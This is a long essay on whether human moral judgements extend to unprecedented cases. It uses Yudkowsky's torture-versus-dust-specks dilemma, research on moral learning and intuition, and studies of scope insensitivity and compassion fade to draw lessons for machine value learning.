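# How human values extend to unprecedented situations, such as vast numbers of tiny harms

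## The torture and dust specks case and the question it raises

People form their moral judgements in situations of ordinary kind and size. A child learns to share and not to hit, and an adult decides whether to keep an awkward promise or how much to give to a stranger. From this experience, and from stories and arguments about cases a little beyond it, each person builds up a stock of familiar situations, real and imagined, about which they already have fairly settled judgements. Ethicists and moral psychologists ask what happens to those judgements in situations far outside that stock, and more recently so do people who want machines to act on human values.

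One of the simplest ways a situation can be unprecedented is in sheer number. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, posed such a case in a blog post on 30 October 2007, and people have argued about it ever since. *How bad is the torture option*, a page on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes his wording in full. He chose years of torture as one of the worst things that can realistically happen to a single person, and a speck of dust in the eye as the least bad thing that is still bad. The speck causes a moment's slight irritation, "barely enough to make you notice", until a blink clears it.

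In the dilemma, you must choose whether one person is "horribly tortured for fifty years without hope or rest" or 3^^^3 people each get a dust speck in the eye. Neither will happen to you. The number 3^^^3 is a finite whole number, though an absurdly large one. Yudkowsky ended the post with "I think the answer is obvious. How about you?" but did not say which answer he meant. He explained in the comments that he expected other people to find a different answer obvious and did not want to prejudice them.

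Readers almost immediately looked for ways to avoid the dilemma. One commenter pointed out that some of the 3^^^3 people will be driving, and that if the speck makes even one in a hundred billion of them crash, a tremendous number of people will die. Someone had already written in the thread that the phrase "barely enough to make you notice" was there to exclude any other ill effects, and Yudkowsky said outright in a later discussion that the specks have no distant consequences, including car crashes. The post itself is less explicit, but the case clearly needs this stipulation, because without it the choice is between one torture and a vast number of deaths, which hardly anybody would find puzzling.

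Other readers said that a dust speck rounds down to nothing, and that 3^^^3 times nothing is nothing. But Yudkowsky had picked the speck as the smallest thing that is bad at all, a harm so slight that the person who suffers it barely notices. One reply in the thread said that anyone who thinks a speck isn't bad at all should substitute something slightly worse and face the question again.

It also matters that each person gets exactly one speck. A single person with 3^^^3 specks in the eye would be seriously harmed, but here each person blinks once and carries on, and nobody suffers anything worse. If the specks amount to something terrible, they do so only as a sum over separate people, which no one experiences.

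### How large 3^^^3 is

The arrows, or carets, belong to a notation that the computer scientist Donald Knuth introduced in 1976 for numbers too large to write in the usual way. Each extra arrow means repeating the previous operation. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, which is repeated multiplication, so 3^3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows mean repeated exponentiation, so 3^^3 is 3^(3^3), a tower of three 3s. You work out a tower from the top down, so this is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987, and not 27^3, which is 19,683.

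Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation. As Nesov, in *Knuth's Up-Arrow Notation*, sets it out, 3^^^3 is 3^^(3^^3), which is 3^^7,625,597,484,987. That is a tower of 3s more than seven and a half trillion layers tall. The first few layers go like this:

- A tower of one layer is 3.
- A tower of two layers is 3^3, or 27.
- A tower of three layers is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion.
- A tower of four layers is 3 raised to the power of 7.6 trillion, a number with roughly 3.6 trillion digits.

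For comparison, the known universe contains around 10^80 atoms, a number with only 81 digits. Yudkowsky reckons that you could write out the four-layer number on 100 square kilometres of paper. The five-layer number has more digits than the universe has atoms, and there are more than seven trillion layers after that.

Nesov adds that 3^^^3 contains very little information, since a very simple computer program can generate it. Anyone can write the number in five characters and understand the rule that produces it, but this doesn't help them picture that many people, and neither does their experience with crowds or nations.

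When asked later whether he might have got the sums wrong, Yudkowsky said he had used a number large enough to make the sums unnecessary. A rough calculation on the *How bad is the torture option* page illustrates this. It assumes that a person has ten moments of awareness per second and that discomfort comes in twenty degrees, each twice as bad as the one below, with a dust speck near the bottom and torture at the top. A moment of torture is then 2^19, or 524,288, times as bad as a speck. Fifty years contain nearly sixteen billion such moments (the page gives one and a half billion, which is the number of seconds), so the whole torture is as bad as about eight quadrillion specks, or one speck for everybody on a million planets as populous as Earth.

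The calculation openly relies on estimates, since nobody knows the true rate of human awareness or the true scale of pain. With 3^^^3 people, the uncertainty makes no difference. Even if the torture were a trillion times worse, or a trillion trillion, the specks would outweigh it before you had climbed past the fourth layer of the tower of exponents. Yudkowsky was willing to let the torture have lasting consequences as large as a moderately sized galaxy. But the size of the number doesn't establish that the harms can be added up at all. The calculation assumes that a speck and a torture lie on one finite scale, and that you can add positions on that scale across different people. Many of those who reject Yudkowsky's answer do so because they reject one or both of these assumptions.

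### Two reactions that collide

An intuition here means that a case or claim seems right or wrong to someone before any argument. The dust speck case prompts two intuitions.

One answer is that no number of dust specks could be as bad as fifty years of torture. Most of the people who commented in 2007 seem to have felt this, and some of them found it too obvious to need defending. A cell biologist wrote that he saw little meaning in adding up separate specks. Another commenter counted specks and minutes of torture separately, objected to almost any increase in the minutes of torture, and had no preference about the number of specks. People who answer this way usually think that torture differs from irritation in kind, so no amount of irritation can equal it. This view is still common. When Bentham's Bulldog (2026) defended the opposite answer in *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*,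 a commenter replied by analogy that even a trillion low-frequency radio waves will never knock loose an electron as a single gamma ray can.

The other intuition is that any real harm, repeated often enough, can add up to any amount of badness. If one speck is a little bad, two specks in two people's eyes are worse than one, and it is hard to see why the thousandth victim, or the trillionth, should matter less than the first. Bentham's Bulldog remarks that enough specks of dust are together bigger than a mountain, and thinks badness works the same way. The economist Robin Hanson said early in the 2007 thread that torture was the obvious answer, all else being equal. Yudkowsky eventually said he agreed, and Hanson then noted that they seemed to be in a minority.

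The same person often has both intuitions. One of the first people to comment on the post felt convinced both that specks can't outweigh torture and that enough repetition can make a small bad thing arbitrarily awful. He sided with neither. He wrote that his mental moral machinery "wasn't designed for questions with numbers like 3^^^3 in", so he profoundly mistrusted any answer he might find obvious.

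Yudkowsky objected that we nearly always have excellent reason to mistrust our judgement, and that we have to choose anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. He answered the complaint that nobody will ever face 3^^^3 of anything by comparing the case to software testing. If a tester finds an input that crashes a program, the programmer should fix the flaw it reveals, even if no user would ever type that input. The commenter agreed that Yudkowsky had found a bug, but did not see why this meant he should pick one of the two options when his judgement was untrustworthy here and no actual decision depended on his answer.

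Both have a point, and they are partly talking about different things. A person can decline to answer the question and still want to know what the flaw is.

### Three diagnoses

Aggregation is adding up harms or benefits across different people to decide what to do. Nearly everyone does it sometimes. For example, a rescuer who can reach either one drowning swimmer or five is aggregating if she goes to the five because there are more of them. People disagree about how far to take it. Full aggregation is the view that enough harms, however small, can outweigh any single great harm. Classical utilitarians, who judge actions by the total happiness and suffering that result, accept it. So do some philosophers with no sympathy for utilitarianism, and Bentham's Bulldog lists Michael Huemer, Dustin Crummett and Philip Swenson among them. Partial aggregation is the view that harms can be added up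 against a greater harm only if each is close enough to it in size. Someone who holds it might accept that many lost limbs outweigh one death, but deny that any number of dust specks outweighs torture.

Given Yudkowsky's stipulations, full aggregation implies that you should choose the torture, and partial aggregation implies that you should spare the one person. Neither label explains why so many people recoil from choosing the torture. There are at least three explanations, and they have very different implications.

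People who choose the specks may simply misjudge large numbers. When Yudkowsky gave his own answer, he attributed that choice mainly to scope insensitivity, the tendency of feelings, donations or stated values to change little when the number affected changes a lot. One reader who came round to the torture answer said he intuitively tends to round 3^^^3 down to about twenty. Bentham's Bulldog, whose main argument moves from torture to dust specks by small steps, supports it with the same diagnosis, saying that a billion years of torture strikes us as almost exactly as bad as a million years, although it is a thousand times longer. If this diagnosis is right, people who choose the specks have made something like a mistake in arithmetic, and they would change their minds if they could feel the size of the number.

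Or they may understand the number and refuse, on sound principle, to add up the harms. A commenter in the original thread objected that the charge of scope insensitivity assumes people are attempting a utilitarian calculation and failing, when they may never have attempted one. He argued that in ordinary life a harm has to reach a certain size before its victim would bother to seek redress. People shrug off smaller harms, which do not become wrongs just because many people suffer them. On this account, people would give the same answer even if they fully grasped 3^^^3, or if more arrows were added to make the number larger.

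The remaining possibility is that our values give no settled answer here, because human moral responses developed in a different environment, among numbers of people that a mind can grasp. People would still react strongly to the case, but their reactions wouldn't be evidence that their values contain an answer. A participant in a later LessWrong discussion said that his moral judgement did not accept 3^^^3 dust specks as an input. He was comfortable correcting his factual beliefs about enormous numbers for bias, but not his moral judgements. He had a model of an ideally rational agent to guide the factual corrections, but no model of an ideally moral agent, and he doubted that there was one.

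Which diagnosis is right matters a good deal for value learning, which means inferring what people value from their choices, statements or ratings so that a machine can act on it. Suppose that most of the people who supply the ratings prefer the specks. If they have misjudged a number, a machine that copies their answer will repeat the mistake. If they are applying a principle, a machine that corrects their answer will override something they care about. And if their values don't settle the question, the machine will have recorded a preference that none of them really has, and may apply it in other cases just as strange.

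## How moral judgements are formed in familiar situations and why they may not extend to new ones

All three diagnoses depend on where moral reactions come from. Most people who meet the dust speck case react within seconds, even though nobody grows up making choices about 3^^^3 people or having those choices corrected. They must be drawing on what they learned from other cases.

### Learning what feels wrong

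In *The rat-a-gorical imperative*, the psychologist Joshua Greene (2017) explains quick moral reactions using a distinction from computer science between two ways of learning from reward. In one of them, model-free learning, an animal attaches a good or bad feeling directly to an action in a particular setting. Suppose a rat in a maze turns right out of a red room and finds cheese. The next time it is in the red room, it feels an urge to turn right, though it doesn't know there is cheese next door. Arriving in the red room now feels good, so if the rat got there by turning left out of a blue room, the left turn picks up some of the good feeling. By chaining feelings together like this, the rat can run a whole maze with no idea where it is going.

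In model-based learning, the animal builds something like a map of where the cheese is and where each turn leads, and uses it to work out a route. A map takes up memory, searching it takes time, and every step is a chance to make a mistake, so feelings are often the better guide. But they do badly when something changes. If the cheese is moved, a rat with a map only has to correct the map, whereas a rat guided by feelings has to unlearn its habits. In one well-studied kind of experiment, researchers train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, take the rat out, feed it until it has lost all interest in food, and then put it back. Under some conditions, it starts pressing the lever again.

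Greene thinks people acquire much of their aversion to violence in the model-free way, an idea he takes from the psychologists Molly Crockett and Fiery Cushman. A child who hits another child sees tears and gets scolded. She sees the same thing happen to other children, and eventually hitting feels wrong to her before she thinks about its consequences. In *Moral Learning*, the philosopher Peter Railton (2017) describes an experiment by Cushman and colleagues that fits this account. People were averse to hammering on a trouser leg that contained only a plastic pipe, and to pulling the trigger of a heavy fake gun pointed at the experimenter's face. They knew these actions would do no harm, but the actions looked like ones that normally do.

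Personal experience, culture and genes all shape what feels wrong. Greene treats culture and genes as the results of trial and error over longer periods. For example, an animal with an inborn fear of its predators benefits from the experience of its ancestors.

He says this produces good judgement only if the learner has good data, meaning a set of cases that represents the problems she will later have to solve, and good training, meaning feedback that matches her values. Whether the data are good depends on what she goes on to do. Someone who learned to fish in the Caribbean may well manage in the Mediterranean, but will be lost ice fishing in Manitoba.

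Everyday moral life mostly meets both conditions. People get plenty of practice at sharing and keeping promises, and others soon let them know when they get it wrong. Greene thinks intuition is a fairly good guide there, but a much worse one in disputes between groups, because each group rewards its members for sharing its biases. In the dust speck case, the main problem is probably that nobody has had practice with anything like it, rather than group loyalty.

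### When features that went together separate

Quick moral judgements respond to features of a situation, and in ordinary life many of these features occur together. A hard shove, for example, is usually deliberate, frightening and harmful. Someone can learn that shoving people is wrong without working out which of these features makes it wrong, and she will have seen few cases that could help her tell. The distinction only matters when a new case has some of the features without the others.

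*New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) compares two common moral judgements. Nearly everyone thinks there is nothing wrong with a pleasant, low-key ten-minute conversation with someone you disagree with, and the law allows it. Most people think it is wrong to brainwash people until they will obey any order and betray everything they used to believe in. These judgements don't conflict because no human can brainwash most people through such a conversation. Armstrong points out that an AI may well be able to. People have fallen in love in under ten minutes, and nobody knows how hard it would be to rewrite someone's goals in that time.

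Suppose it becomes possible to reshape someone's mind through conversation. Our approval of conversation might have rested on the belief that people should be free to talk to each other, or on the assumption that the listener's mind would stay largely intact. Until now nobody has had to say which. Armstrong concludes that you can't settle the matter just by looking at people's choices or asking what they prefer, or even what they would like their preferences to be. People would answer that the conversation is probably fine, and it would be hard to tell how much that answer depends on what they expect to happen.

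I suspect few readers will hesitate over the extreme version, because a conversation's pleasantness hardly matters once you know it will make the listener blindly obedient. So people can sometimes still judge a case when features that usually occur together separate, because it becomes obvious which one their judgement depended on. Milder versions are harder. Imagine a conversation that uses only true statements and changes the listener's mind on one political question nine times out of ten. Ordinary persuasion is fine and brainwashing isn't, but experience with either doesn't tell you whether this conversation is acceptable.

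The dust speck case separates features that are at least as hard to rank. In familiar situations, the events that do the most total harm usually also do the gravest harm to individuals. A flood is worse than a leaking roof on both counts. With the specks, the total harm (if harms can be added up) is enormous, but no individual suffers more than trivially. Torture also usually occurs with other features, such as a torturer who enjoys his power and a public that learns to tolerate him. Yudkowsky mentioned none of these when he stated the case, but a reader's horror of torture developed in a world where they were normally present.

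### Agreement on ordinary cases and divergence at the extremes

Scott Alexander's 2018 Slate Star Codex post *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* describes the same problem more generally. People with strong arms usually have a strong grip, yet in the data he shows, the person with the strongest arm doesn't have the strongest grip. He finds the same pattern in surveys of happiness, where which countries come out happiest depends on the question. Scandinavian countries come first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people are asked how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people are asked how meaningful their lives are. Australia looks very good if the measure is who is least depressed.

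Alexander imagines how a child might learn the word "happy". Her father points to a millionaire with a loving family and says he must be very happy. Her mother points to a prisoner in chronic pain and says he must be very sad. After enough of these lessons the child can use the word, but the examples don't show whether it means being satisfied with your life or feeling cheerful, because the millionaire is both and the prisoner is neither. If she then compares a satisfied but not very cheerful Finn with a cheerful but less satisfied Costa Rican, she will still have an opinion about which is happier, and another child who had the same lessons may have the opposite one. Both will say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea, and they could agree on 99.9% of such questions without ever finding out that they mean slightly different things by the word.

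Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the available evidence fits several rules that disagree about new cases. Alexander thinks morality is the most important example. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who think morality consists of rules all agree that you should give to charity and not steal from the poor, because they all learned from much the same ordinary cases. In his caricature, following each system to its limit leads the utilitarian to fill the universe with rats on heroin, the believer to spend all his time singing praises inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, and the follower of rules to become a libertarian. A moral system is plausible largely because it gives the right answers about ordinary cases. If its rivals give the same answers, that success is no reason to trust it over them in an extreme case.

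Two standards for judging outcomes can agree closely overall and still rank different outcomes highest. If scores on both standards follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.9, the standards will agree about 86% of the time on which of two randomly drawn cases is better. They will mostly disagree about pairs with similar scores.

If a case scores *x* on the first standard, its expected score on the second is 0.9*x*, and actual scores scatter around that value with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.9²), or about 0.44. For a case one standard deviation above average, the expected score on the second standard is 0.9, a shortfall of 0.1, which is small compared with the scatter. For a case six standard deviations above average, which is roughly one in a billion, the expected score is 5.4. The shortfall is now 0.6, while the scatter is still 0.44. If the best of a billion cases by the second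 standard also scores about 6, this case would have to exceed its expected score by nearly 1.4 times the scatter to match it, which happens about one time in twelve. So the best case by one standard is rarely the best by the other, although the two agree about nearly everything else.

Alexander came to doubt his own comparison because a score of 5.4 is still superb, just as the person with the strongest grip also has very strong arms. But on a religious view, a universe converted into tissue that feels only euphoria is an abomination, not a close second. He prefers a comparison with the map of the San Francisco Bay Area's trains. It doesn't matter which line you take from Balboa Park to West Oakland, because they all run along the same track. After that, the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map.

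The train map fits the dust speck case better than the calculation with 0.9 does. That calculation assumes the trend still holds in extreme cases. A harm with an astronomical total but a barely noticeable effect on each victim falls outside the trend, so we can't use a correlation measured across floods and leaking roofs to estimate how bad it is.

Alexander adds that the split also occurs within individuals. His own moral instinct is to do whatever follows the Red Line, the Green Line and all the others. That works until the lines diverge, after which every option seems repugnant because each means abandoning something he cares about. This fairly describes the commenter in 2007 who was convinced both that specks can't outweigh torture and that small harms can add up without limit.

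He thinks this is a problem only for people who, like him, take morality to be a matter of what we mean by it. If there are moral facts independent of us, he says, you can just do what is right. I don't think it is that easy, because someone who believes in such facts still has to find out what they are. If she does it by checking theories against her reactions to cases, the same ordinary cases will fit the same several theories.

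### How far moral learning reaches

Railton holds that moral learning is part of how people build models of the world in general, including models of what helps and hurts others. He thinks these models can produce sensible answers to cases the learner has never met. The account so far has made the learner look rather passive, absorbing reactions from whatever cases come along, and Railton thinks this underrates what people and other animals do with their experience.

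Some of his evidence comes from rats. When a rat rests after exploring a maze, its brain replays the maze, and recordings show activity for directions in which the rat never ran. The brain even begins to put together short cuts the rat has never taken. Other evidence comes from children. By the age of three or four, children normally distinguish moral rules from conventions and treat breaking a moral rule as more serious, though it seems unlikely that most parents have deliberately taught them to. From around six, some children in meat-eating families refuse to eat meat, and they are more likely than children in vegetarian families to give animal suffering as their reason. Since nobody around them behaves this way, they seem to have extended to animals a concern they learned about people.

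On this view, an intuition is the conscious output of a large unconscious model. Railton compares it to a native speaker's sense that a sentence is odd. The speaker may be unable to explain what is wrong with it, but the feeling carries a lot of information about the language.

He and Greene test their views on the same pair of cases. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five workers unless you divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people say you should. In Footbridge, you can only stop the trolley by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path, and most people say you shouldn't, even though the numbers are the same. Greene attributes the difference to an aversion to violence, which people have learned because violence almost always ends badly. Footbridge stipulates that a violent act will end well, but people still feel the aversion. In Greene's words, we rely on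 intuitions "trained up in one maze and then tested in another". His account is a debunking explanation, meaning that it gives reason to distrust a judgement by explaining why people hold it.

Railton finds the explanation promising but incomplete, because habits of this kind fade when they stop being useful. If the bulb on your cellar stairs stays dead for weeks, you eventually stop reaching for the switch. Yet philosophers who have spent years thinking about Footbridge, and who know that the push saves five people, still feel that it is worse than pulling the lever. Railton takes this as a sign that the intuition reflects some real difference between the cases. I find this argument weaker than it looks. People who reach for the switch get feedback, because the stairs stay dark. Philosophers who think about Footbridge never push anyone or meet the five people saved, so their habit has had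 little chance to fade.

Railton's other argument uses a new case. You are getting off a crowded bus, next to a large man, when a suicide bomber runs at the closing doors. If you shove the man into the bomber, both of them will die. If you don't, the bomb will go off inside and kill the bomber and five passengers. You will be unhurt either way. In an informal poll of 42 students in an introductory ethics class, 70% said that you should push and 28% that you shouldn't. If people were simply averse to violent pushing, most should have said that you shouldn't. Railton admits that the two cases differ in far too many ways for a controlled comparison. Still, the result suggests that people respond to more than the push.

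Greene grants this. He suggests that the shove on the bus may trigger the same aversion, with the context making it easier to override, and he says he would feel better about letting the man fall than about pushing him. But he doesn't accept that subtle learning makes the resulting intuition flexible. A lifetime of varied experience can shape a reaction that is still fixed at the moment of choice. You can overrule your horror at pushing the man, but you can't make it go away. Greene thinks the same would hold if the intuition did come from an unconscious model. If the rules of English grammar changed overnight, the newly correct sentences would still sound wrong to you, however sophisticated the way you learned the old ones. Thinking for longer may not help either, because if you don't know which of your reactions is wrong, you may just average the good ones with the bad.

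Railton and Greene describe nearly the same limit on learning. Railton says that a learner's picture of social reality can only be as good as the sample of experience behind it, and he uses this to explain how children pick up prejudices from the society around them. Greene says that he and Railton differ in emphasis but not fundamentally. He also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman, who studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein, who studied the intuitions of experts. They agreed that the quality of intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and how much opportunity the person has had to learn its regularities.

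The dust speck case does very badly on that test, even if Railton is right about models. The rat that finds a short cut is still inside a maze it has explored. The young vegetarian extends her concern from people to pigs, but a pig in pain resembles a person in pain in the respect she cares about. Neither has to decide anything like how 3^^^3 blinks combine, and nobody has ever had feedback on a question of that kind.

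Greene recommends that in strange cases we trust our feelings less and reason explicitly from goals to consequences. People often object that this only swaps one intuition for another, since the belief that it's better to save more lives is also an intuition. He replies that this belief concerns a goal that applies in countless settings, whereas the aversion to pushing is a response to a type of action. That seems a good answer for Footbridge, where hardly anyone disputes that five deaths are worse than one. It is less helpful with the specks, because people dispute which outcome is worse, and we need to know that before we can reason from goals to consequences.

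### Why limited judgements feel general

People rarely notice when they are outside the situations where their judgement is reliable. Robin Hanson explains why in *Intuitions Have Context*, on Overcoming Bias. We learn from experience how to fry an egg, carry a couch or free a stuck door, and we also get a sense of how general these methods are. They feel as though they'd work in at least 99% of the situations people meet, and they do. But most of the universe has temperatures and pressures very different from ours, and the methods would probably fail in at least 99% of those places. Our sense of how general they are comes from the same small sample as the methods themselves, so we can't rely on it outside that sample.

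Hanson thinks moral intuitions work the same way. Each of us has seen only a tiny fraction of the social situations in human history, and probably a much smaller fraction of those still to come. His clearest example comes from his book *Age of Em*, which describes a future society of copied minds. Each mind saves an archive copy of itself every five minutes of its own time, and most copies exist for only a few hours. Unexpectedly erasing a copy in this society is about as serious as stepping on someone's toe. Killing normally destroys a person's whole future, but here it loses only a few minutes, so a rule against murder that seemed to hold everywhere would have little point.

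He also argues, much less convincingly, that slavery was a sensible way to treat defeated enemies in the ancient world, because freed captives might take revenge and enslaving them was kinder than killing them. Even if slavery was the least bad option that kept the victors safe, it could still have been a terrible wrong to the people enslaved, which is mostly what people who condemn slavery have in mind.

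The argument is also hard to apply to any particular intuition, because a belief learned from a narrow range of cases may still hold outside it. Children learn to count with fingers and apples, yet arithmetic holds for 3^^^3 apples. Someone who thinks that torture is the right answer will say that adding up harms is like arithmetic, while someone who chooses the specks can say that it is more like frying an egg, a method that works in kitchens but may not work elsewhere. Hanson's argument gives both of them a reason to be less confident, but it doesn't show which is right.

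### Far-fetched cases and ordinary-looking ones

If intuitions are unreliable in strange cases, perhaps philosophers should stop using such cases to test moral principles. *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?* (Elster, 2011, *Journal of Applied Philosophy*) examines two arguments for this view. The first is that moral principles exist to guide action in this world, so cases from other worlds, with ray guns and imaginary creatures, are irrelevant. The second is that our moral competence doesn't work on such cases.

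Elster considers the argument from this world importantly flawed. One difficulty is that a moral principle has implications even for worlds nobody will ever visit. The view that only the total amount of suffering matters is a claim about what makes outcomes bad, so it applies to worlds with ray guns too. If one of its implications is plainly false, the view is wrong about what matters, and it works well in this world because total suffering usually goes along with whatever does matter. Yudkowsky's comparison with software testing relies on much the same idea. Besides, what is possible in this world keeps changing. Armstrong's ten-minute brainwashing was science fiction when he wrote about it, and he wrote about it because he thought it might become real.

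Elster finds the argument from competence plausible because he thinks we can't apply our moral competence to a case we haven't properly imagined. He doesn't think the competence itself is confined to cases from this world. Strangeness alone is therefore a poor guide to which cases to avoid. A talking badger is outlandish, but we can easily imagine one begging us not to kick it, and easily see that we shouldn't.

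The dust speck case completely fails Elster's condition, even though it contains no strange devices or creatures. Anyone can imagine a speck, but fifty years of torture is very hard to imagine, and 3^^^3 people are impossible to imagine. A reader who consults her feelings is therefore reacting to a different case, with a much smaller crowd. This counts against her reaction, whichever outcome she prefers. It doesn't count in the same way against an argument whose steps she can each imagine, or one that uses the number without requiring her to picture it.

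Some philosophers would keep using imaginary cases. *How to use imaginary cases in normative theory* (2022) restates the objections to them in terms that social scientists use for experiments. An experiment lacks internal validity if something other than the factor under study produced the result, and external validity if the result doesn't carry over to other settings. Imaginary cases can fail in both ways, but the article denies that this is a decisive objection to the method. That seems right up to a point, since scientists don't give up experiments because some are badly designed. But a scientist who doubts an experiment can often run a better one, and it is hard to see how anyone could design a better case involving 3^^^3 people.

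The philosopher Stephen Butterfill doubts that we can even recognise an unfamiliar case when we see one. His lecture notes *Which Moral Scenarios Are Unfamiliar?* use Greene's definition, on which a problem is unfamiliar if we have too little evolutionary, cultural or personal experience with it. Philosophers like fine distinctions and odd cases, so they are more likely than most people to run into such problems. But a bizarre case can have familiar parts. Hardly anyone has stood on a footbridge above a runaway trolley, but most people know about betrayal, using others and being used, and having no good option. To show that a case is familiar, you would have to identify all its key components, show that people have experience of each, and show that combining them adds nothing unfamiliar. In the dust speck case, blinking and choosing on behalf of other people are familiar, and almost everything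 strange comes from multiplying a tiny harm by a vast number of people.

His other reason applies even to cases that look ordinary. Every quick mental process trades accuracy for speed. If you have to judge at a glance which of two nearly equal lines is longer, you will make more mistakes than if you take your time. Quick processes therefore have what psychologists call signature limits, characteristic patterns of error that persist in adults and don't go away with expertise. If quick moral judgement has them too, it will be unreliable in some situations that seem ordinary, even for people with a great deal of experience. Butterfill doesn't identify any such situations in morality, so for now this is only a reason for suspicion.

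The suspicion also depends on a comparison with physics, where people's quick judgements about how objects move can be false. Butterfill considers what would follow if moral judgement were more like judgement about language, as Railton suggests. On any standard view, linguists couldn't discover that native speakers' quick judgements about their own language are systematically distorted, because those judgements help make the language what it is. It would then be hard to make sense of the idea of an unfamiliar problem in ethics, and this line of attack on philosophers' cases would fail. But linguists have also become wary of relying on experts' judgements about which sentences are acceptable, and they increasingly want careful experiments. Butterfill thinks philosophers who favour the comparison with language should likewise support their claims about particular cases with controlled studies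 before they build arguments on them.

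## How feeling and valuation respond to growing numbers of victims

The controlled studies that Butterfill asks for already exist for questions about numbers. Since around 1990, economists and psychologists have asked people what they would pay or give to help various numbers of victims, and some have also recorded the participants' bodily reactions. Yudkowsky based his diagnosis of scope insensitivity on this research. It supports his claim that people often respond weakly to numbers, but how weakly depends a great deal on how the researchers ask the question.

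### Paying to save birds

The best-known study came out of the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska in March 1989. Exxon expected the authorities to base part of their claim for damages on a survey of what people would pay to prevent such harm. Economists call this method contingent valuation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Natural Resources*, they use it to estimate the value people place on certain goods simply because those goods exist. Exxon hired economists at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to find out how reliable the method was.

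In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers the most their household would pay each year, through higher prices, to put nets over ponds of waste oil where migrating waterfowl land and die. Different versions of the questionnaire said the nets would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. In May and June 1991, 1,205 people in two Atlanta-area malls filled it in, about 400 for each number. After the economists removed answers they considered invalid, the average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. The median was $25 for all three numbers.

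The economists tested whether people would pay more for more birds, and they detected no increase. They weren't looking for a proportional rise, since a household willing to pay $80 for 2,000 birds probably doesn't have $8,000 a year to spend on 200,000. They might have missed a modest rise, because answers varied so much from person to person. A rough calculation from the published spreads suggests that the true average could have been up to $37 higher for 200,000 birds than for 2,000, which would still be an increase of less than half for a hundred times as many birds.

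Exxon stood to gain from this result. Kevin Boyle, one of the economists, wrote in a foreword to the 2010 edition that the company put no pressure on the team and had no influence over what they studied or how. In his preface to the same edition, William Desvousges recalled that the team was responding to a list of research ideas from Exxon, and he thanked its staff for guidance on all aspects of the work. He also said he had expected the survey to pass such a simple test, and the result surprised him.

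People may have considered the number of birds and still given similar answers. In early trials of the questionnaires, many people guessed what the programme would cost instead of saying what it was worth to them, and several worried mainly about children falling into the ponds. The team changed the wording to prevent both. Still, a shopper who sees her answer as a fair share of the price of the nets has no reason to offer more when the nets would save more birds. Another might care about the waterfowl population but not much about each bird, in which case 200,000 deaths could matter little more than 2,000 if the population recovers from either.

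In 1993 a panel of experts convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration responded to results like these by requiring a scope test, in which separate groups of people value different amounts of damage and researchers check whether the values increase with the damage. Economists have argued ever since about how often a well-designed survey passes. Defenders of the method tend to blame failures on vague or implausible questions. Boyle wrote in 2010 that it was still difficult to establish whether people's answers respond to scope, partly because the test shows each person only one amount.

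### Feeling and calculation

People can value something by feeling or by calculation. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, found that numbers matter much more when people calculate. In one of their experiments, which Li, Liu and Li (2019) summarise in *Frozen by stress*, people said how much they would donate to save pandas. Those who saw photographs offered about as much for one panda as for four, while those who saw a dot for each panda offered significantly more for four. Hsee and Rottenstreich conclude that when people rely on feeling, the value they give rises between none and one but hardly changes as the number grows further.

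One explanation, which *Affect as an Ordinal System of Utility Assessment* proposes, is that feelings rank things without measuring how much better or worse one is than another. You may be able to judge very reliably by feeling that fifty years of torture is worse than a speck of dust. But to work out how many specks would be as bad as the torture, you also need to know how much worse the torture is.

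Another is that feeling depends on a mental picture, and people can picture only a few victims at once. When you try to imagine 3^^^3 people with dust in their eyes, you probably see one person blinking, or perhaps a crowd. The psychologist Paul Slovic has long argued that vivid mental images produce the feelings that move people to help. He and several colleagues have also tested a stronger claim, that sympathy and giving can fall as the number of victims grows. They call this compassion fade.

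In *Compassion Fade* (2014), Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues first asked 208 students in Sweden to imagine donating up to 70 kronor. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl facing hunger, some about Moussa, a nine-year-old boy, and some about both, with photographs. On average they offered 37.7 kronor to a single child but only 26.3 in total to the pair. When another 168 students made the choice with 70 kronor they had just earned, the averages were closer, at 24.5 for one child and 21.5 for both. This smaller difference is statistically significant only if the test is set in advance to look for a fall and not a rise.

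Next, 107 students saw one, two and eight children in separate blocks while electrodes recorded activity in their smiling muscles. Their gifts fell slightly, from 24.9 kronor for one child to 23.4 for two and 21.3 for eight. Activity in the smiling muscles fell much more steeply, mostly between one child and two. The researchers take this activity as a sign of pleasant feelings, such as tenderness towards the child or the warm glow people expect from helping.

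Giving didn't fall as the number of children grew if they were presented as a family. In a further study with 131 students, the average imaginary gift was 31.8 kronor for one child, 25.9 for two unrelated children and 20.0 for eight. When the same children appeared together in one photograph and the text called them a family, the average was 32.9 for two and 32.1 for eight. This fits the idea that feeling depends on how people picture the victims, since a family is easier to picture as a single thing. It doesn't suggest that people took the number of children into account, since they offered eight siblings no more than one child.

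These results are less relevant to the badness of harm than the name "compassion fade" suggests. As the number of children rose, people felt less pleasure in helping, but their negative feelings didn't decrease. In the study with families, ratings of negative feeling rose slightly, from 2.0 for one child to 2.4 for eight unrelated children. The psychologists Daryl Cameron and Keith Payne propose that people give less to large groups because the distress becomes uncomfortable and they turn their attention away. Västfjäll and colleagues doubt that this explains their own results, because negative feelings didn't predict who gave less. On either account, someone can give less to eight starving children than to one and still feel that it is worse for eight to starve.

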